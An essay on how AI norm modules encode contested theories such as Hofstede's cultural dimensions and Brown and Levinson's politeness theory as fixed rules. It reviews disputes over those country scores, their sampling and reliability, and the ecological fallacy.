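# Contested Social Science Theories as Fixed Rules in AI Norm Modules

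## Norm modules and the theories built into them

A norm module is the part of an AI system that determines which social norms apply and adjusts the system's behaviour to them. These norms are a community's expectations about conduct, such as how to address a superior or how openly to disagree. Some norm modules learn these expectations from examples. Others take them from a social science theory, which engineers encode as a rule in the form of a table or formula. Two theories suited to this use are Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture and the theory of politeness by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, though specialists dispute both.

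Suppose two employees, one in Vienna and one in Dhaka, each ask a writing assistant to draft a message requesting that their manager move a report's deadline from Tuesday to Friday. The user in Vienna receives, "I need three more days for the report. Can we make it Friday?" The user in Dhaka receives, "I am sorry to trouble you when you are so busy. If it suited you, perhaps the report could reach you on Friday." Neither user described the manager or the office's habits. The messages differ only because of each country's score for power distance, which is roughly the degree to which people accept unequal power as normal. The *Country Comparison tool*, a web page from the consultancy The Culture Factor with current scores on Hofstede's dimensions, lists Austria at 11 and Bangladesh at 80.

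The two messages are invented, but tables that would produce them exist. *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue system called DyCAC. Its instruction for high power distance includes "phrase pushes as suggestions rather than commands," and its instruction for low power distance is "Speak as an equal; be plain, direct, and collaborative." Scores above 65 count as high and scores below 35 as low. DyCAC does much more than look up a user's country, and its instructions govern its own side of a conversation. A cruder assistant that read the country from an account setting and kept only the table would behave as in the example.

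### What goes in and what comes out

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper that draws on psychology, philosophy and robotics, gives a working definition of a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Under this definition, queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is a preference, because many people do it without demanding that others do the same.

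On this definition, every norm has a context and an action. When researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. A country score summarises values, which apply across many situations, and it contains neither a context nor an action. A module that starts from country scores has to get both from somewhere else.

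A norm module therefore needs facts about the person, such as a country, a language or earlier messages, and facts about the situation, such as who is asking whom for what. It also needs a store of norms, which may be a table, a formula or a record of how a community behaves. Its output is usually a directive, an instruction about how to speak or act that the module passes to the rest of the system. In DyCAC, the directives go to a planner, which picks the next conversational move, such as conceding a point, and to an executor, which puts the move into words.

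Other designs put the module elsewhere. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar and Blair, 2024) uses the term for an architecture that lets simulated agents learn which of several possible institutions a group treats as authoritative. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), the module edits a finished draft to fit a norm it has inferred. Both DyCAC's table and this kind of editor can sit in what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, the ordinary code around a language model that builds its prompts and processes its answers. An outsider with access to that code can read the table line by line, but a norm that training has spread through the model's weights is much harder to inspect.

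### Hard rules, soft signals and norms learned from examples

A hard rule fixes behaviour whenever its condition holds, whatever else the system has recorded about the person. One example is "If the country scores above 65 on power distance, phrase requests as suggestions." Bangladesh scores 80, so a user in Dhaka who has written forty brisk messages to the same manager still gets a draft that phrases requests as suggestions. A soft signal also shifts behaviour, but other evidence can outweigh it. The assistant might base its first guess about tone on the score of 80, then override that guess because of the forty messages.

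Actual systems often contain both. At each turn of a conversation, DyCAC uses a language model to find countries whose profiles fit what the person has said, and averages those countries' scores according to how well they fit. It also has the model estimate the person's style directly from the dialogue. The two results are then blended as

c = (1 − λ) · c₁ + λ · c₂

where c₁ is the average from the country profiles, c₂ the estimate from the dialogue, and λ the weight on the dialogue. If the countries give 80 for power distance and the person's own style suggests 30, a λ of 0.5 yields 55, a medium score, and a λ of 0.2 yields 70, a high one. So far the country is a soft signal. But the system then cuts the result at 35 and 65 and looks up a directive, so 64 and 66 lead to different instructions while 66 and 100 lead to the same one. Dai and colleagues call the directives "soft control signals"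 because they affect the framing of a reply and leave the choice of move to the planner. That is fair, though the lookup is still a hard rule with a soft estimate fed into it.

The blending seems to help. On CEDAR, a test of culture-specific emotion understanding in seven languages, Gemma3-12B with the full method averaged 37.55 on items with images and 41.90 on text-only items, compared with 34.99 and 41.15 when it used only the best-fitting country profile. The restricted version lacks both the mixture of countries and the direct estimate of style, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

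Culture constrains replies more tightly in *HiCAP* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a user by one culture category and five personality traits, each either high or low. The category sets a baseline of tone and politeness for the whole reply. Personality then adjusts the style word by word, and a penalty during training discourages the average adjustment from drifting away from the cultural baseline. If nobody supplies the category, HiCAP picks the most probable one from the dialogue and treats it the same as a category that came with the data. It does this even when the second most probable category is close behind, so the later steps don't account for the uncertainty.

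Other modules learn their norms from examples. Wynn and colleagues had modules infer a group's rule from its members' messages and, in one design, also from messages the group had refused to answer. The models in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) used a memory of past encounters for a similar purpose. A module can apply a learned norm as either a hard rule or a soft signal.

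### Hofstede's six dimensions

Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, began by comparing countries' average answers to surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. The current model has six dimensions, each scored roughly from 0 to 100. The descriptions below draw on Hofstede (2011), in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, and on *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on the Hofstede website.

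- Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of institutions, including the family, accept and expect an unequal distribution of power.
- Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is the extent to which people feel independent rather than part of a larger whole.
- Masculinity, as opposed to femininity, is the extent to which a society separates the emotional roles of men and women and prizes toughness and winning.
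- Uncertainty avoidance is the amount of anxiety and distrust that a society shows towards the unknown.
- Long-term orientation is the extent to which people see the world as changing and prepare for the future, where a short-term culture looks to the past for its moral compass.
- Indulgence, as opposed to restraint, is the extent to which a society lets people follow their impulses and enjoy life.

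The Culture Factor now labels masculinity "Motivation towards Achievement and Success", with the same scores.

None of these definitions covers the wording of a request. Power distance is about the acceptance of inequality. In a table-driven module, the engineer who fills in the table has to add the assumption that people who accept inequality would rather hear a suggestion than a plain question. The meaning of a term can also change as others adopt it. According to *The 6D model of national culture*, uncertainty avoidance has nothing to do with following rules, although it involves a wish for fixed habits. Dai and colleagues, however, define it as the extent to which people prefer "rules, predictability, and ambiguity reduction".

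### Face and the politeness strategies

Brown and Levinson published their theory in 1978 and revised it in 1987. It rests on the idea of face, which they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that face covers two wants: the want to be approved of (positive face) and the want to be left unimpeded (negative face). A face-threatening act is an utterance that puts either at risk. Criticism, for example, threatens the hearer's positive face. The request for an extension threatens the manager's negative face because it presses the manager to give something up.

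A speaker who is about to commit such an act has five options. Applied to the late report, and ordered from the most threatening to the least, they are:

- Bald on record, with no softening at all: "Give me until Friday."
- Positive politeness, which appeals to closeness and shared aims: "We both want this to be good, so how about Friday?"
- Negative politeness, which respects the hearer's freedom to refuse: "Could you possibly give me until Friday?"
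- Off record, which only hints: "It will be hard to check all these figures by Tuesday."
- Not doing the act: "You will have the report on Tuesday."

Brown and Levinson rank positive politeness as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. They predict the choice of strategy by adding up the social distance between the two people, their relative power and the size of the imposition; a higher sum predicts a more polite strategy. These quantities describe a relationship and a request, which a table of countries does not cover. The two theories still overlap in practice. DyCAC's directive for high power distance is to "preserve face", and the draft for the user in Dhaka, with its apology and its "perhaps", is a typical example of negative politeness.

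### Why engineers use them

Much of the appeal is convenience. Six scores for each of about a hundred countries fit in a small file. The Hofstede website's *Dimension data matrix* offers a 2010 edition of the scores in spreadsheet formats, which researchers may use without asking permission. A program can average the scores, compare them with a threshold or paste them into a prompt. The scores also cover many places where a development team has no staff and little data, and they come with decades of literature to cite when a reviewer asks why the system is more deferential to one user than to another. The politeness formula is similarly convenient because it reduces a delicate social judgement to the sum of three ratings. The main alternative, training a model on local material, requires substantial computation, according to Shen and colleagues.

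This practice is older than today's language models. *Affective-CARA* (2025) cites agent models from 2013 that used fixed Hofstede profiles, and criticises them as unable to generalise beyond predefined stereotypes.

Developers can also point to better scores. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social encounters, DyCAC raised the overall score of the model Qwen2.5-7B from 3.56 to 3.80. Removing the cultural component lowered the score to 3.61, so that component accounted for most of the gain. But it combines the country table with a direct estimate of the speaker's style, which leaves the table's own contribution unclear. Language models also played the other party and graded the conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a manager in Vienna or Dhaka would have preferred the wording.

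### What "contested" means

A theory is contested when some specialists dispute its measurement, scope or use and others defend it with evidence. It matters which of these is disputed, because a norm module may or may not depend on it.

Researchers disagree about whether the survey answers measure what the label names, and whether they still do. Yi argued in *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension* that relations between societies had changed since the early 1980s, and gave a new questionnaire to 2,000 members of organisations in four countries. Hofstede defends the dimensions by pointing to more than 400 significant correlations with outside data, including those linking higher power distance to income inequality and to violence in national politics.

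Scholars disagree mainly about how widely Brown and Levinson's politeness theory applies. Dimitrova-Galaczi calls it the most influential approach to politeness and reports that some linguists regard face as universal, while scholars of Japanese and Chinese object that the theory generalises from Western manners.

Some of the warnings about how the theory is used come from its own proponents. Hofstede wrote that comparing countries and comparing individuals call for different dimensions, and that applied fields that work at several levels risk confusing them. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* cautions that not everyone reflects the culture of their country, but maintains that the score is meaningful because everyone there grew up within that culture. The same page calls a country score meaningless without a comparison to another country, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed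 cut-off. Australia, which scores 38 on power distance, is low in the consultancy's description but medium by DyCAC's thresholds. A module can therefore go wrong even if Hofstede's defenders are right about his measurements.

### From the survey to the sentence

Five steps lead from a theory to the message on the user's screen, and each can fail differently. The politeness formula uses ratings of distance, power and imposition instead of the country score, but the later steps are much the same.

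1. Measure the group. Researchers survey some of the people in a country and reduce their answers to a number, such as the 80 for Bangladesh. The sample may be unrepresentative or the number out of date.
2. Assign the person. The system places the user in a group, from an account setting or, as in DyCAC, from a language model's guess about the dialogue. The user in Dhaka may be a Norwegian engineer on a two-year posting. The manager who will read the message may be Austrian, and a module that profiles only the writer will miss this.
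3. Translate the profile into a directive. Here 80 becomes "high", and "high" becomes an instruction to suggest rather than command.
4. Produce the output. The model has to turn the directive into an actual sentence, and it may apologise so much that the manager overlooks the new date.
5. Correct errors. The user in Dhaka deletes the apology. Under a hard rule it returns in the next draft. A system that treats the country as a soft signal can give the edit more weight than the score, and DyCAC recalculates its profile at every turn, dropping countries that no longer fit the conversation.

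## How country scores are made and what is disputed about them

The country scores come from IBM surveys that were not designed to measure national culture. Hofstede (2006), in *What did GLOBE really measure?*, recalls that company researchers developed the questionnaires from open-ended interviews with staff in nine countries, and that IBM used the surveys as a management tool. His comparison of countries came years later.

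IBM had answers from 72 countries, and Hofstede first used the 40 largest samples. He compared people who did the same kinds of job in each country, using seven occupational categories. Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025) report in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that a country qualified if at least four of those categories had eight or more respondents, so 32 people could have been enough. For the 2001 edition of his book *Culture's Consequences*, Hofstede relaxed this rule and added ten countries with 56 to 132 respondents each. Other scores come from later surveys of different populations, and some are experts' estimates not based on any survey.

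### From answers to dimensions

Hofstede averaged the answers to each question by country, so the rest of his analysis ignored differences among employees within a country. He then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions whose averages rise and fall together. If the countries where many employees fear contradicting their boss are also the ones where few expect to be consulted, for example, one scale can stand in for both questions. Such a scale describes differences between countries, and reading it as a fact about any one employee would be the ecological fallacy.

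Hofstede treated individualism and power distance as separate dimensions on conceptual grounds, even though countries that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. He later argued that national wealth explained most of this link, which almost disappeared once he controlled for it. *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2010), a critique of his work, cites his own figure that the four original dimensions account for 49% of the variance in countries' average answers, so a table of scores leaves out about half of it.

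### A score worked out by hand

Hofstede also published a questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, so that other researchers could measure the dimensions themselves. The current version, VSM 2013, uses four questions for each of the six dimensions, with answers from 1 to 5. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, who gave the questionnaire to language models, reproduce its equations. The one for power distance is

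PDI = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is a country's average answer to question 7, and so on. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, give the wording of the questions, which cover the following:

- Question 2: how important it is to have a boss one can respect (1 is "of utmost importance", 5 is little or none).
- Question 7: how important it is that the boss consults one about decisions involving one's work (same scale).
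- Question 20: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (1 is never, 5 is always).
- Question 23: whether organisations should avoid giving some subordinates two bosses (1 is strongly agree, 5 is strongly disagree).

A country therefore scores high if its people care more about respecting the boss than about being consulted, see a lot of fear, and dislike the idea of having two bosses. For an invented country with averages of 1.8 on question 2, 2.4 on question 7, 3.2 on question 20 and 2.6 on question 23, the sum is 35 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.6 = 36.

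That sum becomes a score once the constant C is added. Researchers choose C to move the results of all the countries in their study into the range from 0 to 100. Luther and Brown explain that if the results span more or less than 100 points, C puts the midpoint of the span at 50. The method needs at least ten countries. Suppose the sums in one ten-country study run from −30 to 50. The midpoint is 10, so C is 40 and the invented country scores 76. In another study, where the sums run from −20 to 70, the midpoint is 25, so C is 25 and the same country scores 61. DyCAC would class the country as high in the first case and medium in the second, even though nobody in it has answered differently. C changes each country's score but not the gap between two countries in the same study.

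Sampling adds uncertainty. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of one point and vary independently, the standard error of this score is about 61 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. The error is 14 points for 20 people, the minimum Luther and Brown cite from the manual, 8 points for 56 people and 3 points for 400. A country table doesn't include standard errors, so a program that reads it treats scores of 64 and 66 as exact.

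### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the best-known critique of the model, subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". Hofstede replied in the same journal.

McSweeney objected that the employees of one firm cannot represent a nation. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between countries, that any set of equivalent samples would do for this, and that IBM had supplied "unusually well matched samples". While teaching at a business school in Lausanne, he had also given some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, none of whom worked for IBM. The main differences between countries reappeared, and because everyone answered in English, translation could not have produced them.

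The reply works only if IBM recruited from the same part of society everywhere. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that its staff were mostly educated and middle class, which is close to average in France but roughly the top 5% in India. Two engineers with the same job could therefore differ greatly in how typical they were of their countries. Surveying managers on a course in Switzerland doesn't solve that problem, since they are an elite too.

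McSweeney also objected to the small samples in some countries. Hofstede's reply didn't address sample size separately, but he said he had kept only data that remained stable across two rounds of the survey. This gives some protection against noise, because a chance difference would be unlikely to recur, though it doesn't show that the respondents were representative of their countries.

Critics also objected that Hofstede assumed a uniform national culture that drives what people do. Hofstede denied this. He wrote that culture is often "redundant" as an explanation because economic, political or institutional factors explain more, and that dimensions are constructs researchers should drop when they stop being useful. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives little support to a hard rule. A norm module that sets its tone from the country alone leaves out the factors Hofstede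 said often matter more.

McSweeney also objected that Hofstede treated answers about work as evidence of culture. On the individualism scale, for example, employees counted as individualist if they valued personal time, freedom in their approach to the job and challenging work. They counted as collectivist if they valued training, good physical conditions such as ventilation and lighting, and the full use of their skills. Few of these items concern loyalty to a group, and Komisarof and Akaliyski report that scholars now largely agree on this weakness.

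In his defence, Hofstede listed more than 400 correlations with outside data, up from about 90 in 1980. Researchers had also carried out four large repetitions of the survey, each covering 15 to 32 countries, with national elites, employees of other organisations, airline pilots and consumers. He acknowledged that such studies usually confirm most but not all of the dimensions, and that different studies confirm different ones.

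This is the best evidence in his favour, and it makes the scores hard to dismiss as an accident of one company's records. Still, a count of successful correlations is hard to interpret without the number that failed. A correlation between power distance and income inequality also shows that the score tracks some difference between countries, but not that "power distance" is the right label for it.

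### The objection from anthropology

Rachel Baskerville criticised Hofstede's model from an anthropological perspective in 2003. According to Gerlach and Eriksson's summary, she argued that he oversimplified, ignored variety within nations and assumed a single, static national culture. Anthropologists tend to look for culture in the practices and meanings that a community shares, and community borders often differ from state borders.

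IBM's Yugoslav employees originally formed one sample, but Hofstede divided them into Croatian, Serbian and Slovenian samples after the country broke up. Switzerland's single score, by contrast, covers two cultures. On its page of older scores, The Culture Factor gives Switzerland 34 for power distance, but describes the French-speaking part as higher and "very similar to France". DyCAC's cut-off for a low score is 35, so a user in Geneva would get the instruction to speak as an equal, even though the Swiss score fits Zurich better.

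Hofstede agreed that nations are not the best units for studying cultures. He used them because they were usually the only units with data, and he considered them better than nothing. Software is less restricted, since a phone's language setting distinguishes most users in Geneva from most users in Zurich. The Culture Factor offers regional and demographic data on request, but its free table has one score per country on each dimension.

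### A test on strikes

Hofstede repeatedly used industrial relations to illustrate the masculinity dimension. He wrote that people in masculine countries such as the United States, Britain and Ireland feel that a good fight should settle a conflict, while people in feminine countries such as the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark prefer compromise. In *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016) compared this claim with official figures for working days lost to labour disputes. They tested it at the country level, where national scores should work best.

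| Country, from most to least masculine | Days lost per 1,000 employees a year, 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 91 | 30 |
| Britain | 21 | 26 |
| United States | 61 | 13 |
| Denmark | 296 | 36 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 12 |
| Sweden | 9 | 34 |

Denmark lost the most days in both periods. Sweden, the most feminine country in Hofstede's index, came second in the later period. McSweeney and colleagues then widened the comparison to eight masculine and eight feminine countries. Japan, the most masculine of the sixteen, lost one day per 1,000 employees a year in the first period and none in the second. In each period, five of the eight countries that lost the most days were feminine.

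Only 3 of the 32 predicted ranks were correct, and a random ordering would get about 2 right. Matching exact ranks is a demanding test, but the prediction also fails a more lenient one. The rank correlation between masculinity and days lost, calculated from the published ranks, is about −0.3 for the first period and −0.1 for the second. Hofstede had associated smaller power distances with a consensus that makes disruptive conflict less likely, but power distance did little better, with 5 of 32 ranks correct.

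Strikes are an imperfect measure of how people handle disagreement. They depend on labour law and union strength, and a single large dispute can dominate a small country's figures. McSweeney and colleagues accept that national culture may still influence industrial relations, and one failed example doesn't invalidate hundreds of correlations. But Hofstede chose the example himself and reprinted it for years, and the figures that contradict it were easy to find.

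The Culture Factor's current description of Austria, which scores 79 on the renamed masculinity scale, says that conflicts are "often confronted directly". A developer could easily turn this into a rule that makes an assistant in Vienna more combative. Austria's score stayed the same while the working days it lost to labour disputes rose from one per 1,000 employees a year in 1996–2000 to 80 in 2001–2005.

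### Whether the questions belong together

The four questions behind a score should measure the same thing. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together, close to 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.70. Hofstede's original scales met this threshold, with 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism across countries.

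The later questionnaires have done much worse. Gerlach and Eriksson report that Paul Spector and colleagues tried the 1994 version in 23 countries and found generally poor reliability values, some of them negative. Hofstede replied that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scales must be reliable, and suggested that poorly matched samples had caused the poor results. Spector and a co-author then controlled for the make-up of the samples and found no improvement.

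Gerlach and Eriksson tested three VSM 2013 scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. To deal with the matching problem, they repeated the analysis on 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. They also compared the full-sample country scores with the published ones.

| Scale | Alpha, full sample | Alpha, young female students | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
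| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

All three scales fall far short of 0.70 in both samples. On the power distance scale, countries where people were more afraid to contradict a boss did not reliably give the matching answers about respect, consultation and having two bosses, so the sum of the four answers has no clear meaning.

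This is strong evidence against the current questionnaire but weaker evidence against the published scores, which come from older surveys with different questions. Gerlach and Eriksson also cite a meta-analysis by Vas Taras and colleagues, which found that replications of Hofstede's work matched his original pattern of countries fairly closely, though less so over time. The published scores are ageing, and a development team is unlikely to get comparable numbers by surveying its own users with VSM 2013.

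### Minkov's smaller model

Michael Minkov, who developed the indulgence dimension that Hofstede adopted, has made some of the most far-reaching changes to the model. He and Hofstede began a revision together but disagreed about how much to change. Minkov continued without Hofstede, using a 2015 survey that MediaCom, an advertising agency, had paid for. *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov et al., 2017) used answers from 52,974 people in 56 countries, chosen to represent national populations instead of one company's staff.

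Minkov's model keeps two dimensions. He merged power distance into individualism because the two were statistically indistinguishable, and he rebuilt and renamed long-term orientation. He recommended dropping masculinity and uncertainty avoidance because their questions were not internally consistent and he could not reproduce their patterns. His model also omits indulgence, though he has not explicitly rejected it. If he is right, a norm module that adjusts separately for individualism and power distance counts the same difference twice, and two more of its six dimensions do not measure anything stable.

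Komisarof and Akaliyski find that the new individualism scores broadly match Hofstede's, with a correlation of 0.75 across 58 countries. The new scores remove some oddities in Hofstede's, which ranked Hungary as the most individualist country in Europe after Britain and placed India above Argentina. They are also more closely related to the rule of law and political freedom, which both men expected to go with individualism. In *Individualism–collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues likewise judge Hofstede's scores less valid and propose their own index for 102 countries and territories. Minkov co-wrote that paper, and Akaliyski has worked closely with him, so these assessments are not entirely independent.

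The new scale also has weak points. It counts arriving on time as a sign of individualism and wanting fame as a sign of collectivism. Minkov and his co-authors admitted that part of their measurement was "not strongly convincing". To add 47 countries, Minkov and Anneli Kaasa instead used World Values Survey questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. The two sets of questions sometimes produce different rankings. The World Values Survey data would make Sweden the most individualist country, but the 2015 survey puts the Netherlands first.

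### The dispute with GLOBE

GLOBE, short for Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness, is a rival study that took Hofstede's work as its model. Between 1994 and 1997, some 170 researchers surveyed about 17,000 managers in 951 organisations and 62 societies. They expanded his five dimensions to nine and gave each country 18 scores by asking, for each dimension, how things are in a society and how they should be.

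On seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, societies that scored higher on how things are tended to score lower on how they should be. For uncertainty avoidance, the correlation was −0.62. GLOBE's editors concluded that the relationship between practices and values was more complex than they had assumed. Hofstede's simpler explanation was that few managers can compare their own society with others, so they complained about it when the survey asked them to describe it. He also re-analysed the 18 scores and found that they fell into five groups closely resembling his own dimensions.

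His explanation is plausible for abstract questions, such as whether a society spells out its requirements in detail. But he was also defending his own model, so it is unsurprising that he found support for it in his rival's data. The two studies also use the same names for different measurements, which is a more immediate problem for anyone building a norm module. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores correlate at −0.62 with GLOBE's scores for how things are, and at only 0.35 with its scores for how they should be. A developer who replaced Hofstede's column with GLOBE's "as is" column of the same name would often reverse the adjustment.

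### Which scores are current

There is no longer a single set of published scores. On 16 October 2023, The Culture Factor replaced its figures for individualism and long-term orientation with those of Minkov and Kaasa, but left the other four dimensions unchanged. Gert Jan Hofstede, who maintains his late father's website, kept the original scores.

| Dimension | Hofstede website | The Culture Factor | Minkov's revised model |
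|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Original scores | Minkov and Kaasa's scores | Redefined |
| Power distance | Original scores | Same as Hofstede website | Merged with individualism |
| Masculinity | Original scores | Same scores, new name | Dropped |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Original scores | Same as Hofstede website | Dropped |
| Long-term orientation | Scores from World Values Survey data of 2005–2009 | Minkov and Kaasa's scores, old name | Redefined and renamed |
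| Indulgence | Original scores | Same as Hofstede website | Left out |

The individualism score for the United States was 91 before the October 2023 change and is now 60. With cut-offs at 35 and 65, a module with the old table hard-coded treats an American user as highly individualist, while one with the current table treats the same user as medium. The order of countries can change too. In Hofstede's ranking, Japan was near the middle and far below the United States, but it now scores 62, two points above. If a rule made the assistant more direct with users from the more individualist of the two countries, it would have applied to Americans before October 2023 and to Japanese users afterwards.

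The Culture Factor offers two explanations for the drop in the American score. Inequality has risen in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden, and the mostly white IBM sample may have made the original score too high. Software that copied the old table has an outdated American score if society changed, but one that was never accurate if the sample was at fault.

*Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, a page on the Hofstede website, rejects the replacement altogether, arguing that Minkov and Kaasa measured a different concept and that their numbers do not belong beside Hofstede's under the same name. It adds that few observers would call Japan more individualistic than the United States. This appeal to common opinion is weak because several other international studies also place the two countries close together, including GLOBE in its measure of loyalty to family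 and similar groups. The objection to mixing the two sets of scores is stronger, because The Culture Factor's table now combines dimensions that Hofstede never accepted with others that Minkov has abandoned, so neither man's research supports the table as a whole.

Even the date of a copy does not always identify its version. In the first week of March 2025, a technical error caused The Culture Factor's website to display older scores, so a program that downloaded the table that week would have stored outdated numbers under a recent date. The messages drafted for Vienna and Dhaka would be the same with either version, because they depend on power distance scores, which the update did not change.

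## What a country average can and cannot say about one person

Even an accurate country score is an average that may describe few of the country's people. The deferential draft is likely to suit the user in Dhaka only if people in Bangladesh cluster closely around the country's power distance score of 80 and power distance is a trait an individual can have.

### Robinson's census figures

The standard demonstration that a correlation across groups can differ from the one across individuals is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson that used the 1930 US census. Among 97 million people aged ten and over, about 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, which gives a small positive correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across states, the correlation was clearly negative, meaning that states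 with a higher percentage of foreign-born residents tended to have a lower percentage of illiterate residents.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Across individuals | Across 48 states | Across 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

Both sets of figures are correct. Immigrants tended to live in states where the native-born were highly literate, and there were too few immigrants to raise illiteracy in those states to the level of the others. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. The correlation between race and illiteracy had the same direction at every level, but it was nearly four times as strong across states as across individuals, and even stronger when the states were combined into nine regions.

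The state and regional figures are totals, which don't show which people have which traits. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over, and 244,000 illiterate residents. From those totals alone, the number of illiterate Black residents could be anywhere from zero to 76,000. The census counted about 4,000. A correlation across individuals requires that count, but a correlation across regions is calculated from the totals alone.

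Inferring facts about individuals from group totals is the ecological fallacy, a term that Hanan Selvin coined in 1958. Robinson concluded that correlations between groups cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. According to Harvard Medical School, a public health team that re-examined his study accepted the calculations but thought that scientists had overinterpreted them. Groups also have properties of their own, such as a state's school laws, which affect the people who live there. A study that looks only at individuals can miss these effects.

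### Two different errors

The term covers two mistakes that affect a norm module differently. McSweeney, in *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), takes the distinction from Fons van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga. A level error assigns a group's score to its members, as when software treats Bangladesh's score of 80 as a fact about the user in Dhaka. A structure error applies a concept at a level where it isn't coherent, as when software assumes that two traits are correlated across people because they are correlated across countries.

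McSweeney repeats a business example of a level error, in which a generalization about a country is applied to particular people in it. The chairman of DaimlerChrysler reportedly decided against appointing a Japanese manager to a plant in India, in the belief that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" "do not go together", although most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

Structure errors, which assume that a trait found in groups also applies to their members, are harder to spot. A hung jury is indecisive as a group only because its members are decisive and disagree. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scale, which combines answers about following rules, staying in a job and feeling stressed, also describes groups but not their members. Venaik and Brewer, in *Critical Issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE National Culture Models*, cite the correlations between these answers from Hofstede's own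 book. Across countries they are 0.58, 0.46 and 0.44, so it makes sense to combine the three. Across individuals they are 0.14, 0.00 and −0.11, so an employee's wish for firm rules barely predicts whether that employee is stressed.

Robinson's equation shows how the two sets of figures fit together. If the same share of the variance in two traits lies between groups, it simplifies to

r = b · r₁ + (1 − b) · r₂

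where r is the correlation across all individuals, r₁ the correlation across group averages, r₂ the average correlation among people in the same group, and b the share of variance between groups. Suppose that 10% of the variance lies between countries and the country averages correlate at 0.8. If the traits are unrelated among people of the same country, the correlation across all individuals is only 0.08.

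A norm module can make a structure error even if it never looks up a country. For example, an assistant might notice a user asking for precise instructions, conclude that the user is high in uncertainty avoidance, and start adding reassurance for an anxious person. The link between rules and anxiety comes from country averages, and Hofstede's data give little reason to expect it in an individual user.

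DyCAC has a related problem. It blends country scores with an estimate of one person's style, which assumes that a dimension means the same thing for a person as for a country. Venaik and Brewer accept that individuals can differ in traits such as their attitude to power, but they object to measuring these traits with Hofstede's scales and recommend scales validated on individuals instead.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

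A level error is more serious when people within a country differ more. If Bangladeshis all had similar attitudes to power, giving each of them the national score would do little harm.

Hofstede calculated that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variance in his survey answers. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang later reanalysed his data and found shares between 1% and 7%, depending on the question. Daphna Oyserman and colleagues reviewed cross-national studies of individualism and put the share at 1.2% for individuals' scores. These figures probably understate the importance of country somewhat, because survey answers contain random error, which counts as variation within countries.

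Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, report a much larger share. They combined 558 studies that measured Hofstede's four original dimensions and found that 16–21% of the variance lay between the 32 countries and regions in their data. However, each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes most of the differences among the people in a sample, so the share for individuals is almost certainly smaller.

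In the same data, seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half the variance in power distance, more than twice as much as country did. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values more like those of a lawyer in Shanghai than those of a construction worker a few blocks away. This doesn't mean a norm module should look up a user's occupation instead, because about half the variance in the sample averages still lay within occupations, and country accounted for more of the variance in masculinity than occupation did.

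Shares of variance in Hofstede's dimensions do not settle the matter for other values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how far people agree on which values matter most. They used three surveys with different questions:

- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries

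Research has found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence, so knowing a person's country adds little information about how important these values are to them.

Only conformity values showed a pattern that would make them good candidates for measuring culture as something a society shares. In Schwartz's theory, conformity includes politeness and obedience, so a country label may be more informative about the things a norm module adjusts than about values in general. But people who value politeness equally can still prefer different wording, and can disagree about whether a request for three more days should include an apology.

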